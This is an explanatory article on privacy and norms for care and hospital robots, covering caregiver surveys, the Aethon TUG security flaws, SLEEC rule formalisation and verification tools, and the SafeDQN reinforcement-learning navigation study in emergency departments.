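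One resident said that trusting the robot meant being convinced that it would keep what he or she told it confidential. Caregivers generally agreed, but they and the therapists wanted the robot to pass on information about residents' physical and psychological condition at the handover. A resident who complains to the robot about her back might therefore find that the therapist already knows. The researchers recommend that the robot ask for her consent before sharing such information. Asking first is reasonable for back pain, but if she is about to faint, the robot should call for help without asking.

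### Walking back alone

After therapy, two residents preferred to return to their rooms alone. One did not want to have to tell the robot where to go, and the other did not want to burden it. A caregiver objected that some residents cannot judge the danger and may have an accident, and that staff then have trouble finding them.

In the proposed compromise, the robot tries to negotiate, then accepts the resident's decision and tells staff that she is walking back by herself. She can be alone, but staff know where she is. That seems a small loss of privacy for someone who understands the risk. The compromise helps less with a resident with advanced dementia, because the message is useful only if a member of staff is free to go after her.

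### The bathroom door

The conflict is sharper in the bathroom, where falls are a serious danger and people least want to be watched. In *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) asked 22 caregivers and 25 nurses and other medical staff in South Korea whether a robot should stop monitoring a man while he undresses in the bathroom. The man has nearly fallen twice and leaves the door open so that the robot can monitor him, but he wants privacy while undressing. The robot was for frail people living in their own homes, but care-home staff face the same question.

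| Question, answered on a scale of 1 to 7 | Caregivers | Medical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Should the robot stop filming immediately if he asks? (7 = stop immediately) | 3.82 | 5.28 |
| Does filming by a robot damage dignity? (7 = no damage) | 5.23 | 3.96 |
| Does privacy or fall detection matter more? (7 = fall detection) | 6.41 | 5.48 |
| May older people or their guardians change such settings? (7 = yes) | 4.86 | 5.08 |

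Both groups put fall detection above privacy. They disagreed mainly about whether filming should stop as soon as the man asked. The medical staff leaned towards stopping, while the caregivers were divided. Their average was just below the middle of the scale, and their individual answers varied widely. Kim and colleagues suggest that the caregivers saw observation as part of their job, like giving medicine or keeping records.

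The researchers tried to satisfy both sides with Dori, a prototype that looks like a teddy bear. Its software locates points on the body, such as the shoulders, hips and knees, in each camera frame and works out how the joints are moving. A sudden, abnormal change in hip angle suggests a fall. Dori can record that a fall has happened without storing any pictures, so there would be no footage of the man undressing.

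This protects his informational privacy but does little for his physical privacy. The camera still points at him, and during monitoring Dori keeps turning to hold his pelvis in the centre of the frame. He also has to trust that the software discards the images. If he tells Dori to turn off the camera, it explains why monitoring is necessary and asks him to confirm. It normally obeys a second refusal, but for some caregiving functions it may ask up to three times, which prolongs the discussion while he is half undressed.

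The researchers based these settings on the caregivers' judgements because the robot would take over part of the caregivers' role. They did not ask older people about the dilemma, and assumed that older people would have the same goals as their families. A sensor that takes no pictures might suit the man better. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues list radar and pressure mats among the devices that can monitor people for risks, though he would still feel watched with either.

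### When the camera also films the nurse

A camera that films a resident usually also films whoever is caring for her. The German project PfleKoRo was developing a robotic arm to help nurses turn and hold bedridden patients. For *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system* (2022), Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues held focus groups with 16 nurses, nine of whom worked in a nursing home, and interviewed eight patients and relatives.

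Some nurses worried that the robot's cameras and microphones might record private conversations or patients' intimate areas. Another wondered whether their employer trusted nurses' professionalism or was "a boss who looks at these recordings". Another asked whether health insurers could use the data. Staff in the Canadian care homes had similar fears about the telepresence robot.

These worries were real, but other issues mattered more to the nurses. One nurse saw no problem because the camera captured only a moment in time. Asked to name up to three of the most important issues, the nurses mentioned safety ten times, the effort of using the robot eight times, and personal privacy once. They had also brought up safety themselves, whereas the moderators had asked directly how the robot could compromise privacy. However, none of the nurses had yet worked in front of the robot's camera.

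### The security flaws in TUG robots

In *Is it always watching?* (2025), a study of attitudes to home robots, about half the participants were concerned about audio and video collection, but only a few were concerned about navigation and mapping. A robot that someone else can steer combines these risks, because an intruder could choose where to point the camera.

This became a practical concern with the Tug, the delivery robot that Mutlu and Forlizzi had studied. In April 2022, *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, described five flaws in the server that controls these robots. Without logging in, an attacker could have created administrator accounts, obtained encoded login details or taken control of robots. CISA rated the most serious flaw 9.8 out of 10 and warned that an attack could expose sensitive information or stop the system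 working.

CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs* reports that Cynerio, a healthcare security company, found the flaws in December 2021 and worked with Aethon, the manufacturer, from January through the government's disclosure process. According to The Hacker News' *JekyllBot:5 Flaws Let Attackers Take Control of Aethon TUG Hospital Robots*, an attacker could have impeded deliveries of medicine and spied on patients, staff and the inside of the hospital.

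Aethon fixed the flaws with version 24 of the software. CISA says the company checked every site that used the product to make sure that firewalls were active and systems were updated. As of April 2022, the agency knew of no public exploits aimed at these flaws, though this does not rule out an intruder whom nobody noticed. The flaws were a serious weakness, but this evidence does not show that anyone used them to breach patients' privacy.

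Good manners, such as knocking, would not have protected a patient, who cannot tell from a robot's behaviour whether a stranger is looking through its camera. She depends on the manufacturer and the hospital's IT staff to prevent this, and she will probably never meet them.

### What the law requires and what it leaves open

Data-protection law addresses some of these privacy concerns. According to Nielsen and colleagues, their German project must process personal data only with the consent of the people concerned, collect only what the purpose requires, and delete it immediately afterwards. European law also accepts some grounds other than consent, such as the provision of care. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report that official guidance in Australia covers the collection, security and disclosure of personal information, including audio and video. They add that the European Union's AI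 Act requires measures such as risk management and human oversight for systems that influence health and safety.

Consent is difficult to manage in a care home because a resident's understanding may decline after she has agreed, staff change from shift to shift, and visitors come within range of the microphone without having agreed to anything. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues therefore treat consent as something to keep checking. They recommend processing data on the robot where possible, sharing only relevant events, such as a suspected fall, and showing each carer only what that carer needs. Older people are more comfortable when a light shows that a microphone is on and when they can review and delete recordings.

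The law regulates the robot's manners much less than its handling of data. A home could obtain every consent and delete every recording on time, and its robot could still enter while a resident is washing. Data-protection rules do not specify how long it should wait after knocking, how quietly it should mention an appointment or how often it may ask again after a refusal. Care regulations cover a few such points, but most are matters of custom. Engineers who want a robot to respect these customs have to specify them in detail, including whether it may open the curtains while somebody is undressed.

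## Writing norms as rules: the curtain example and the SLEEC method

When a user tells a robot to open the curtains, the robot should open them, unless the user is undressed. Townsend and colleagues wrote this rule for a robot that helps people dress in their own homes, but it would make as much sense in a care-home bedroom. It is a SLEEC rule, a machine-checkable rule that expresses a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norm.

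A SLEEC rule can have five parts. The curtain rule needs only three, so the table adds a daylight condition and a one-minute limit to illustrate the other two.

| Part | What it does | Curtain example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Brings the rule into play | The user asks the robot to open the curtains |
| Guard | Adds a condition that must be true at that moment | It is light outside |
| Response | Sets what the robot must do | Open the curtains |
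| Time limit | Sets how soon | Within one minute |
| Defeater | Names circumstances in which the rule gives way | Unless the user is undressed |

A defeater can have its own response. Here, the robot leaves the curtains closed and tells the user why. Defeaters make the format useful for unwritten norms because people usually state a norm in its simple form and leave out the exceptions. For example, a care worker training a new colleague might tell him to open the curtains when residents ask, without thinking to add that he should wait until they are dressed.

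### From dignity to a pair of curtains

Townsend and colleagues derive rules from broad principles. They treat dignity as a norm in all five SLEEC categories, and their examples of respecting it in care include helping people wear religious vestments and leaving doors open so they can move about easily. But US nursing-home inspectors cite homes for leaving doors open during care. Respecting dignity can therefore mean opening a door or closing it, so an engineer cannot use the principle until somebody has decided what the robot will be doing and where.

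For the dressing robot, the main principles are privacy, autonomy and avoiding harm. The next step is to find a proxy for each, something more concrete that the robot can act on. The user's agreement stands in for autonomy, and keeping a half-dressed person out of sight stands in for privacy. The robot can recognise speech and work the curtains through the home's automation system, so a first rule could be to open the curtains when the user asks.

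Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and developers then look for ways the rule could cause harm. Open curtains could expose a user who is getting dressed, so obeying her would protect her autonomy but reduce her privacy. If the group decides that privacy matters more here, it adds the first defeater.

The group then has to check the longer rule again, because a new exception can create a new problem. For example, someone might become very upset if the robot refuses to open her curtains. Townsend and colleagues therefore add a second defeater, which has the robot open the curtains if she is highly distressed. They record the first defeater as good for privacy but bad for autonomy and psychological health, and the second as the reverse. They also suggest another exception for when the lights are off at night, since nobody could then see in.

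This shows how the method works, but the finished rule is not very considerate. The robot keeps the curtains closed if a woman calmly asks three times for them to be open, but opens them if she becomes highly distressed. A good carer would probably say, "Let's get your shirt on first," and open them a minute later. The robot's explanation, that the curtains cannot open while "you, the user, are undressed", would also be embarrassing if a visitor were at the door. And because the rule was meant for a private home, it does not cover a roommate, who might be undressed too.

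### From a list of rules to a working robot

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a process in which writing the rules is only one stage. Its example is ALMI, a prototype home robot with wheels and an arm, for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped choose its two tasks, which are helping someone cook pasta and calling for help after a fall or a fire.

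In the first stage, developers list what the robot can sense and do. ALMI has a timer for mealtimes and can tell the user it is time to eat, check whether she is busy, and delay the reminder.

The second stage is to write rules, which can be done with Townsend and colleagues' method. One of ALMI's rules is that at mealtime the robot informs the user within 10 minutes or, if she is occupied, reminds her later. The rule sets no limit on how much later, so a forgetful person who was busy all afternoon might miss lunch.

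In the third stage, software checks the rules for faults. In the fourth, engineers build the rules into the robot. They label its training data to show which actions comply in which situations, and add guardrails, separate software that monitors the robot's decisions and blocks those that break a rule. Because the guardrails are separate, a care home could change its policy on emergency calls without retraining the whole robot.

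The fifth stage checks the robot's design against the rules. Calinescu and colleagues imagine a team that mistakenly designs ALMI to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and she agrees to a call for help. The rule allows four minutes, but the checking tool finds a sequence of events in which five minutes pass before the robot makes the call, because it does not interrupt its task.

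Calinescu and colleagues say a project should stop if any stage fails and going back to an earlier one does not help. For example, the people involved may be unable to agree on the rules, or the robot may become useless once developers remove a camera that invades privacy. They regard cancellation for such reasons as a positive outcome.

### A fall and a fire

Two of ALMI's rules show why the third stage is needed. Each is sensible by itself:

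- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless she does not agree, in which case do not call within four minutes.

Calinescu and colleagues set the ban on calling at four minutes in their list of rules but at three in their discussion. The calculation below uses four. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later.

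| Minutes after the fall | Fall rule | Smoke rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | She refuses help, and the ban begins | Does not yet apply |
| 1 | No call allowed | The alarm sounds, and a call is due by minute 3 |
| 2 | No call allowed | A call is still due |
| 3 | No call allowed | The deadline passes |
| 4 | The ban ends | The robot has already broken the rule |

The robot has to break one of the rules. To find out when this happens, let s be the number of minutes between the fall and the alarm, and b the length of the ban in minutes. The smoke rule requires a call between s and s + 2. The fall rule forbids any call before b. The robot cannot obey both if the ban covers the whole period in which it must call:

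s + 2 ≤ b, or s ≤ b − 2

With a four-minute ban, the rules therefore conflict if the alarm sounds less than two minutes after the fall. (At exactly two minutes, they conflict only if the robot may not call at the instant the ban ends.) If the alarm sounds at minute three, the call is due by minute five, so the robot can wait for the ban to end at minute four and still call in time. With a three-minute ban, the rules would conflict only if the alarm sounded during the first minute. Calinescu and colleagues say the conflict arises when the alarm sounds within three minutes, which is too long a window for either ban.

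They suggest cutting the ban to one minute. The formula then gives s ≤ −1, so no alarm that sounds after the fall can cause the conflict. Even if the alarm sounds at the moment she falls, the robot can call between minute one and minute two. Any other ban shorter than two minutes would also work.

Even with the shorter ban, a robot that delays its call may be unable to obey both rules if the alarm sounds before the fall. Suppose the alarm sounds 90 seconds before the user falls and refuses help, and the robot has not yet called. The smoke rule requires the call within 30 seconds of the fall, but the ban lasts for 60. The rules are still consistent, because the robot could have obeyed both by calling as soon as it heard the alarm, although the smoke rule allowed it to wait.

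The repair has other drawbacks. A robot that obeys the ban may wait up to a minute before reporting a fire. The ban also protects the user's refusal for only one minute, after which the rules neither require nor forbid a call. Most people would probably expect the robot to respect her refusal for as long as she is able to refuse, unless there is a fire. Calinescu and colleagues seem to intend this, since they describe a finished robot in which the smoke alarm takes priority over the refusal. But their revised rules shorten the ban without stating that priority.

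The original fall rule has a second fault. It forbids the robot to call for help when a person is unconscious, because she cannot agree to the call. The revised rule forbids the call only if she is responsive and does not agree. The robot therefore needs a way to tell whether she is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether she answers. This would help someone who is unconscious, but it would help less with a resident with dementia who says she is fine because she does not understand that she has broken her hip.

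### What the checking tools can prove

The checking tools look for four main kinds of fault.

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, the robot cannot obey all the rules | A fall and refusal, followed by a smoke alarm |
| Redundancy | Removing a rule would not allow the robot to do anything new | A rule to call within five minutes of a smoke alarm, alongside the two-minute rule |
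| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule while something undesirable still happens | The user undresses when the curtains are already open |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules prevent something the robot is meant to do | The robot may not call for an unconscious person |

The curtain rule is insufficient because it applies only when somebody asks the robot to open the curtains. Townsend and colleagues have another rule, which tells the robot to close the curtains when dressing the user, unless she is on the third floor or above. That rule covers the times when the robot dresses her, but not when she undresses by herself.

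*Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the tools, SLEEC-TK. It translates rules into a timed process algebra, a mathematical notation for events that happen in sequence. According to Calinescu and colleagues, a program called a model checker then looks for pairs of rules that conflict or make each other redundant. The toolkit can also compare the rules with a model of the robot's design, and this comparison revealed the late emergency call.

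The other tool, described in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), examines all the rules together. It translates them into logical formulas and searches for a situation that satisfies them all. To test whether the rules are sufficient, people first have to describe an outcome they want to prevent, such as a user being visible from the street while undressed. If the tool finds a situation in which this happens even though the robot obeys every rule, the rules are insufficient. To test whether the rules are too restrictive, people describe something the robot should be able to do, and the rules fail if they leave no way of doing it.

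Faults are common even when experts write the rules. In a preliminary study by Kolyakov and colleagues, eight people, including a lawyer, an ethicist, a doctor and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules. The tool found 40 faults, about one for every six rules.

These proofs are useful for showing that a set of rules is consistent, or that a design follows the rules, as long as the people using the tools have described the situation correctly. They cannot show that a camera will recognise an undressed person or that the rules are considerate. For example, a consistent set of rules could still allow a robot to announce everyone's medication in the corridor. The tools also cannot test for a harm that nobody has thought to describe.

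### What language models add

The checking tools treat the name of each action as a symbol without meaning, so they miss conflicts that are obvious to people. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two rules for a robot with a low battery, one to mute notifications and the other to send the user a warning. The robot cannot usefully do both, but the tools do not detect the conflict.

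Feng and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to suggest such connections in nine existing case studies. It proposed 103, and a majority of the reviewers judged 53 of them correct, so people still had to discard almost half. Adding the 53 to the analysis revealed 13 more faults, nine of them in the rules for DAISY, a system that guides patients through triage in an emergency department. The reviewers were also co-authors of the study, although Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who developed the method. GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

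Language models can also explain faults to people who do not read formal notation. When SLEEC-TK's checker finds a conflict, it outputs only a list of events and clock ticks. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes using a language model to turn that list into a short story about what goes wrong and to suggest two repairs.

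Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tested the tool. They had 25 minutes to fix four faults in a set of rules. Both groups fixed all four with the language model, one in half the time, but only two each without it. The session without the model came second for both groups and used a different set of rules, so they may have been tired or had a harder set. The experts found the explanations helpful but had some trouble with the syntax.

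In both cases, the language model helps people write the rules but does not decide what the robot does, and people remain responsible for the result. This matters because a repair can remove a conflict in the wrong way. Deleting the user's right to refuse a call or adding an exception for fires would each make the fall and smoke rules consistent, but only the exception would keep the norm that the rule was meant to express.

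### Following the rules in real time

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) go further by making a robot follow the rules as it works. They wrote nine rules for an imagined humanoid robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercises and meals at a rehabilitation centre. Their software monitors the situation, works out which rule applies and controls the robot's actions accordingly.

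In 750 simulated cases, the software chose the right response every time, taking 0.076 seconds on average. But it received the facts of each case directly rather than detecting them through cameras or microphones. The test therefore shows that the software applies the rules correctly when given the facts, which is much easier than recognising that a patient is in pain.

The team also demonstrated one rule on a real robot called ARI. Under this rule, when the patient stops exercising, ARI shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. If she has done too few repetitions, it encourages her. If it has already encouraged her, it asks how she would like to continue, and if the exercises are causing her physical problems, it suspends the session and calls a nurse. The prototype did not yet implement time limits, including the minute's rest.

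The order of these exceptions is questionable. De Sanctis and colleagues had the robot check for physical problems only after encouraging the patient, so that it would not stop sessions unnecessarily. They leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary programming. But a patient who stops because her knee hurts would first hear the robot urging her on, whereas a physiotherapist might well ask about the knee first. The team consulted four academic experts on such rules, all from fields related to computer science, and a nurse or a patient might have objected to the order.

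The evidence for the SLEEC method comes from prototypes, simulations and case studies. None of these studies follows a robot in routine use in a hospital or care home, so they cannot show whether residents would find a robot with SLEEC rules more considerate than one without them.

### Can a robot tell that someone is undressed?

To keep neighbours from seeing an undressed woman, the robot has to detect that she is undressed, and the obvious way is to use a camera, which also intrudes on her privacy. Townsend and colleagues' dressing robot has several cameras to track the user's posture and limb movements, but they note that a motion sensor raises fewer privacy concerns if it uses infrared or ultrasound instead of a camera. Some of the robot's calls to its support team use only sound because the user may not be fully dressed.

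An infrared motion sensor can detect that someone is in the room, but not whether she is wearing a blouse. The robot could sometimes work out whether she is dressed without using a camera. If it is dressing her itself, it can keep track of the garments it has taken off and put on. If she undresses by herself, it could ask whether she is ready for the curtains to open, as a person outside the door would. Asking would interrupt her briefly but require no pictures, and it would work only if she can understand the question.

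Any such method will make mistakes. If the robot wrongly decides that she is dressed, it exposes her to the street. If it wrongly decides that she is undressed, it refuses a reasonable request from an adult in her own room. Most people would think the first mistake worse, so a careful engineer would make the robot refuse when in doubt. The robot might then often refuse a resident who likes sleeveless dresses, even though she is dressed.

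ALMI's mealtime rule has a similar problem with the word "occupied". A user may be on the phone, praying or watching a film, and the robot would have to watch or listen to find out. A soft light by the user's chair might work better, because it could signal that lunch is ready without the robot knowing what the user is doing. The user could ignore the light until they were free.

Calinescu and colleagues propose solving the privacy problem by going back to the first stage and removing the sensor that causes it, or adding one that invades privacy less. If no combination of sensors and rules is acceptable, the developers should not build the robot. They also acknowledge that detecting what people are doing and what they want takes a lot of computing power, and that the robot has to decide how often to check again. Consent to a service might last for weeks, but whether someone is undressed can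 change in seconds.

### Who decides when people disagree?

Someone has to decide whether privacy or autonomy matters more when a resident wants her curtains open. Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, explored such conflicts in 21 focus groups with 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Each group consisted of older people, relatives and friends who cared for them, or professional carers. In one scenario, which is close to ALMI's fall rule, a man named Louis does not want his robot to alert his family when he falls, but his family wants it to.

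The participants preferred compromise, persuasion and negotiation. They tended to think that autonomy should come before other values, except safety in certain cases. They also thought that any agreement the user and the robot's provider had made before the robot arrived was relevant. A care home could apply this by asking residents about falls, curtains and visitors when they move in, and letting them change their answers later. But the participants were discussing imaginary robots in private homes, where there are no roommates to consider.

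Refusing medicine is a harder case, because the patient may come to harm. In an online survey, researchers asked 223 people in the United States what a robot might do if a patient called Annie refused her medicine. They offered 12 possible actions and varied what would happen to Annie without the medicine, using eight non-fatal conditions from mild to severe.

More than 75% of respondents gave the same answer for about half the combinations of action and condition. They agreed that the robot could repeat its request and that it must never restrain her. If the condition was severe, they accepted that the robot should record her refusal and tell a doctor or someone she trusted. They disagreed about sharing this information in milder cases, and about how far the robot could limit her freedom in the most serious ones.

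The researchers concluded that surveys could produce workable rules. Respondents had disagreed about a lot, but the researchers suggested that people had imagined different robots and would agree more about a particular robot in a particular place. That is plausible, but some of the disagreement is probably about values, and a better description of the robot would not remove it. The respondents' median age was 34, and few worked in health care. One of the resulting rules was that the robot should always repeat its request. The residents of the Swiss nursing home might object to this rule because they had not asked for a robot that would try to persuade them.

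How urgently the patient needs the medicine also matters. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) includes urgency in its method for mapping such decisions and writing rules with defeaters for them. A robot could then accept it straight away if a patient refuses vitamins, but call a nurse if the patient refuses insulin.

Townsend and colleagues had already replied to the objection that people will never agree. They concede that discussion may not resolve every conflict and may reveal deeper disagreement than anyone expected. In their view, an open process makes the rules legitimate even without a consensus, and people who cannot agree can still decide on a policy. This is a reasonable answer, because the robot has to do something even when the resident and her family disagree about her curtains, and leaving them closed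 favors whoever wants them closed.

Legitimacy then depends on who takes part. Townsend and colleagues would include users, carers and members of the public as well as lawyers and ethicists. Lawyers and ethicists are good at spotting conflicts between principles, but they may not know how it feels when a robot refuses to open your curtains. In practice, most of the people who tested the tools were professionals, and neither Kolyakov and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues describe any participant as a patient or a care-home resident.

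### Can a finite list cover unwritten norms?

Nobody in this field claims that a rule can cover every case. Townsend and colleagues quote the computer scientist Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can tell a person what to do in every conceivable circumstance, as do Calinescu and colleagues. Townsend and colleagues add that a rule containing every possible exception would be too long to learn or use. They propose adding defeaters as new cases come up and stopping when further work no longer increases confidence in the rule.

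People also learn a workplace's norms this way, but they can generalise from a few examples. A new carer who has learned not to open the curtains while a resident is undressed will also avoid leaving the bathroom door open or letting a visitor in. The robot needs separate rules for the door and the visitor, or a broader rule that will need its own exceptions.

Long lists are also hard to keep consistent. Feng and colleagues report that a lawyer and a doctor worked systematically through the abilities of Casper, a robot for people with dementia living at home, and wrote 57 rules. The rules contained 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies, even though the pair had checked them by hand. Another pair used the full method, with automated checks, and ended up with 26 rules and no unresolved conflicts. The comparison involves only two pairs, but it suggests that careful writers need the software more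 as their lists grow. Computing time is less of a constraint. In De Sanctis and colleagues' tests, the program that evaluates the rules typically took less than a third of a second for sets of about 300 clauses.

A robot will still meet situations its rules do not cover. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution* (2025) outlines what the robot would have to do when its instructions conflict in a new way: recognise that the conflict is new, work out what kind it is, look for relevant information, compare possible actions, and check whether the chosen one has solved the problem. The first step may be the hardest, as it was for the models in the *NormAct* simulations.

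Rules seem best suited to norms that people can state in advance and that matter enough to justify the work of writing them as rules, such as when to call for help or what to do after a refusal. They are less suited to giving way in a corridor. How early a robot should pull aside for a bed depends on its speed, the width of the gap and how urgently the staff are moving, which would be difficult to write as a list of exceptions. Some researchers therefore have robots learn such norms from data.

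## Learning when to keep clear: navigation in an emergency department

Emergency departments often treat patients in the corridors when the rooms are full, so a robot carrying supplies may have to pass right beside a resuscitation. Staff can usually tell at a glance which trolley to keep away from. Taylor, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021) tried to give a robot a rough version of this judgement in *Social Navigation for Mobile Robots in the Emergency Department*. Their system, SafeDQN, estimates from video how urgently ill each patient is and learns a delivery route that avoids the sickest.

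### Judging acuity from the people around a bed

SafeDQN relies on two ideas, which the researchers drew from the emergency-medicine literature and several years of design work with staff. Sicker patients tend to have more people treating them, and those people tend to move faster. One program counts the people in a video clip, another measures how much they move, and SafeDQN combines the two:

acuity score = v × P ÷ (1 + T)

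Here v is the average speed of movement in the clip, P is the largest number of people in it, and T is the number of patients being treated in the department. With nine patients, six people moving at a speed of 0.5, on an arbitrary scale, give a score of 0.30, and two people moving at 0.1 give 0.02.

If the department has 19 patients, the first team's score halves to 0.15, even though their patient is just as ill. The same patient still ranks highest, but fewer critical patients would reach a fixed cut-off for high acuity when the department is busy. Taylor and colleagues say each department would need to tune the cut-off. They suggest a higher one where many patients are critical, so that the robot can still find a way through.

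They knew of no suitable video from real departments, so they collected footage from YouTube and television programmes, using search terms such as "gunshot wound trauma" and "Boston Med". They cut it into 689 clips of 100 images each and used the number of people in each clip to label 139 as high acuity and 550 as low. They do not report asking clinicians to check the labels. The tests can therefore measure whether the robot avoids crowded beds, but not whether those beds held the sickest patients.

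A robot can easily misjudge how serious a case is if it relies on the number of people around the patient. Eight students may gather round a stable patient with an unusual fracture, while one nurse looks after a man having a stroke. Lack of movement can also mislead, because a team may stand almost still while a doctor puts a tube into someone's windpipe, a procedure that a robot should not interrupt. Television probably strengthens the association between crowds and emergencies by favouring dramatic injuries treated by large teams.

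The estimate is better than these examples suggest, though, because the robot mainly needs to avoid disrupting treatment. It can pass a very ill patient without interrupting anyone if nobody is treating them at that moment. The riskier mistake is to underestimate the urgency of a case because the team is small or motionless. A hospital could make this mistake less likely by giving the robot the urgency category that nurses assign each patient on arrival, but the robot would then hold health information about every patient it passed.

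### Learning from rewards and penalties

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a score for the result, and gradually comes to choose the actions that lead to the highest total. Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots*, a survey of more than 100 studies, give the standard formula for one common version, called Q-learning:

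Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the program's current estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in situation s and chooses well afterwards. The immediate reward is r, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action in the next situation, s′. γ sets how much weight later rewards get, and α sets how much each experience changes the estimate.

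Suppose the program's estimate for moving right is 0.50. It makes the move, loses 0.04, and reaches a square where the highest estimate for any next move is 0.80. With γ at 1 and α at 0.5, the new estimate for moving right is 0.50 + 0.5 × (−0.04 + 0.80 − 0.50), or 0.63. The estimate rises because the move turned out better than predicted. SafeDQN uses a neural network to make these estimates.

SafeDQN learned on a simulated map divided into squares, with five high-acuity and five low-acuity clips in random places. When the robot entered a square, it observed the clip there. It could move up, down, left or right, and during training it made about one move in ten at random to discover new routes. It could not wait or slow down, and the patients' locations never changed, so it learned which route to take but not how to give way to someone coming towards it.

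| Event | Score |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination | +1 |
| An ordinary move | −0.04 |
| Entering a low-acuity patient's square | −0.15 |
| Returning to a square already visited | −0.25 |
| Entering a high-acuity patient's square | −0.30 |
| Entering the area of a patient's room | −0.75 |

The robot also receives a penalty for leaving the map. It learns from its mistakes, so it has to enter many critical patients' squares before it learns to avoid them, which is a good reason to train it in simulation.

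### A short route and a long one

Suppose the robot can reach its destination in six moves, one of which takes it past a patient, or in ten moves past nobody. The last move of either route earns 1 point. The long route's other nine moves cost 0.04 each, so it scores 0.64. On the short route, four ordinary moves cost 0.16, so it scores 0.84 minus the penalty for passing the patient. (This ignores any discount on later rewards.)

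| Penalty for passing the patient | Short route | Long route | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04, as for an empty square | 0.80 | 0.64 | Short |
| 0.15, low acuity | 0.69 | 0.64 | Short |
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.64 | Either |
| 0.30, high acuity | 0.54 | 0.64 | Long |

With SafeDQN's values, the robot should pass a stable patient but go round a critical one if the detour is short enough. A detour of k extra moves is worthwhile only if 0.04 × k is less than the penalty minus 0.04. For a critical patient, this allows six extra moves. If the detour adds eight, the robot earns more reward by going past the resuscitation.

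The penalties also add up in ways that a nurse might not accept. For example, two routes might be equally long, with one passing three stable patients and the other passing one critical patient and two empty squares. The penalties for those squares total 0.45 on the first route and 0.38 on the second, so the robot would probably take the second, past the critical patient. A written rule could forbid this, but with rewards the designers would have to raise the high-acuity penalty and then check what else had changed.

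### What the simulation showed

Taylor and colleagues compared SafeDQN with a robot that moved at random and with two standard shortest-route algorithms, A* and Dijkstra's. They ran each method 100 times on four maps, with two ways of measuring movement in the clips. The table averages the results over all eight combinations of map and measure.

| Method | Moves per route | High-acuity penalties per route | Low-acuity penalties per route |
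|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 231.5 | 6.2 | 11.8 |
| A* | 11.5 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Dijkstra | 11.4 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| SafeDQN | 11.4 | 0.06 | 0.75 |

SafeDQN disturbed fewer critical patients than the standard methods did and a larger number of stable ones, as its rewards encourage. The researchers found its advantage over both standard methods on high-acuity penalties statistically significant. But about 70% of that advantage came from one of the eight combinations, in which A* averaged 1.0 high-acuity penalties, Dijkstra 1.5 and SafeDQN 0.3. In most of the other combinations, the standard methods also rarely met a critical patient.

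UC San Diego's announcement, *This System Helps Robots Better Navigate Emergency Rooms*, overstates the results when it says that SafeDQN produced the most efficient and safest paths "in all cases". In one combination, SafeDQN took 17.2 moves on average and incurred 0.1 high-acuity penalties, while A* took 11.2 moves and incurred none.

SafeDQN's routes were also sometimes shorter than those from Dijkstra's algorithm, which is designed to find the shortest possible route. The methods were therefore probably not solving exactly the same problem, so small differences in route length mean little.

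A* and Dijkstra also had no information about acuity. A fairer test would have added SafeDQN's penalties to Dijkstra's edge weights. Dijkstra could then have found the best route on a static map without any training. I think the study is better evidence that acuity information is useful than that a robot needs reinforcement learning to use it. Learning might be more useful in a real department, where the corridors change from minute to minute.

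All the tests took place in simulation, not on a physical robot in a working department. Taylor and colleagues planned to try SafeDQN at a medical training centre, where a robot would deliver supplies to students during practice sessions. They expected blocked views, noisy images and privacy concerns to make the real task harder. Kabir and Mysorewala's survey, published four years later, still lists SafeDQN as tested only in simulation.

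### Predicting where people will walk

SafeDQN chooses a corridor, but the robot still has to get past the people in it. Human-aware planning helps by predicting their paths. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning*, the study with the cluttered corridor, tested a planner called CoHAN on a simulated bedside robot intended for a hospital in Rome.

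CoHAN treats a planned path as an elastic band that it can stretch and bend. It assigns one band to the robot and one to each of the two nearest moving people, then adjusts all three together to find the lowest total penalty. The penalty depends on travel time, distance from obstacles and how quickly the robot can turn or speed up. Around people who are standing still, CoHAN adds one penalty for coming too close and another for approaching from behind, where the robot might startle them.

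This works when people move roughly as predicted. If someone stops, the robot may keep waiting for them to walk away. CoHAN is then supposed to switch to a simpler mode that predicts paths only for people who are moving. If the way is still blocked, the robot should reverse slowly until it finds room, let the person pass and then continue.

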